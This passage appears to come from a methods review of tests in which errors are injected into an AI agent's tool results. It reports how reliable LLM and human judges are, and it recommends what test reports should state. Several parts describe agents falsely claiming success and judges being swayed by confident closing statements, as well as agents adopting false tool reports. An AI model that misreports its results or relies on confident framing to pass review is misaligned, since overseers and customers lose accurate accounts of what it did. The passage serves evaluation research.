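How well a judge can tell faulty runs from correct ones depends heavily on what it can see. Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct runs that a judge flagged from the share of faulty runs that it flagged. This difference was about zero when the judges saw only the final answer, because they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. It rose to 75 percentage points when they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it received.

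A poor grader can hide the effect of an injected error. When three language models judged Gurram's pairs by majority vote, the error rate appeared to rise by only 2.5 percentage points. It rose by 22.0 points when a program graded the pairs by recalculating the right answer from the simulated tools. The language models compared each answer with a stored reference, but many references were only task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai".

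Human graders had the same problem. Three people judged 100 runs against the stored references and usually agreed with each other. Their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18 runs. The recalculated data supported the program on 16 of these, and the other two were unclear. Agreement between graders therefore doesn't show that they are right, especially when they all rely on the same poor reference.

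An agent's confidence can also mislead language-model judges. Advani asked five models to distinguish false claims of success from real successes in τ²-bench. No judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task description. The judges tended to treat confident closing statements as evidence of success. This is a particular problem in an injection test, because an agent that believes a false report will usually sound confident. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

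Judging whether an agent adopted an error is different from noticing that something went wrong. He et al. gave a language-model judge the details of each injected error and used it to determine whether the agent had relied on that error. The judge returned a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the error, and it wrongly labeled 16 of them as reliance.

Another automatic method detected 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence arrived in time, 90% when it arrived late, and 9% when it never arrived. At those rates, it would detect only about 45 of the 101 adoptions in the blocked-update test, and most of the adoptions it missed would be in runs where the agent never checked.

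### What a test report should state

A report of an injection test should name the model and its settings and describe how the model calls tools, because a result that gives only the model's name can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without injected errors rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when Gurram's program showed it the required format for tool calls.

Testers should report whether the injected errors came from logs, their own imagination or a search for harmful cases, as with the tuned noise in AgentNoiseBench. They should also report how often the errors occurred, how long they lasted and whether a repeated call returned the same error.

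**Exposure and counterevidence.** A test report should give the number of runs in which the error reached the agent, and the number in which counterevidence arrived in time, late or never. He and colleagues recommend classifying each run separately, because the same case can turn out differently from run to run. Among the 89 combinations of model and case they ran more than once, 11 changed groups between runs. A claim that agents ignore counterevidence should use only the runs in which it arrived in time.

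Testers should report the agent's failure rate with and without the injected error, along with the number of repeated runs and a confidence interval. They should also disclose whether they excluded tasks that the agent couldn't solve without the error, since the results would then apply only to tasks within the agent's ability.

Avoiding an error, correcting a statement later and undoing the damage are separate outcomes. In the blocked-update test, agents that saw the counterevidence late had stopped endorsing the false report by the end of 26 of 27 runs. In 17 runs, the agent saw the counterevidence first but adopted the error anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the error at the end. A late correction can help the customer, but it doesn't show that the agent made the requested change, so the tester has to check the reservation.

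The tester should measure the grader's own error rate by testing it on runs known to be correct and on copies with known errors, then report misses and false alarms for each kind of error. Interpreting these rates also requires knowing how often errors occur. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right.
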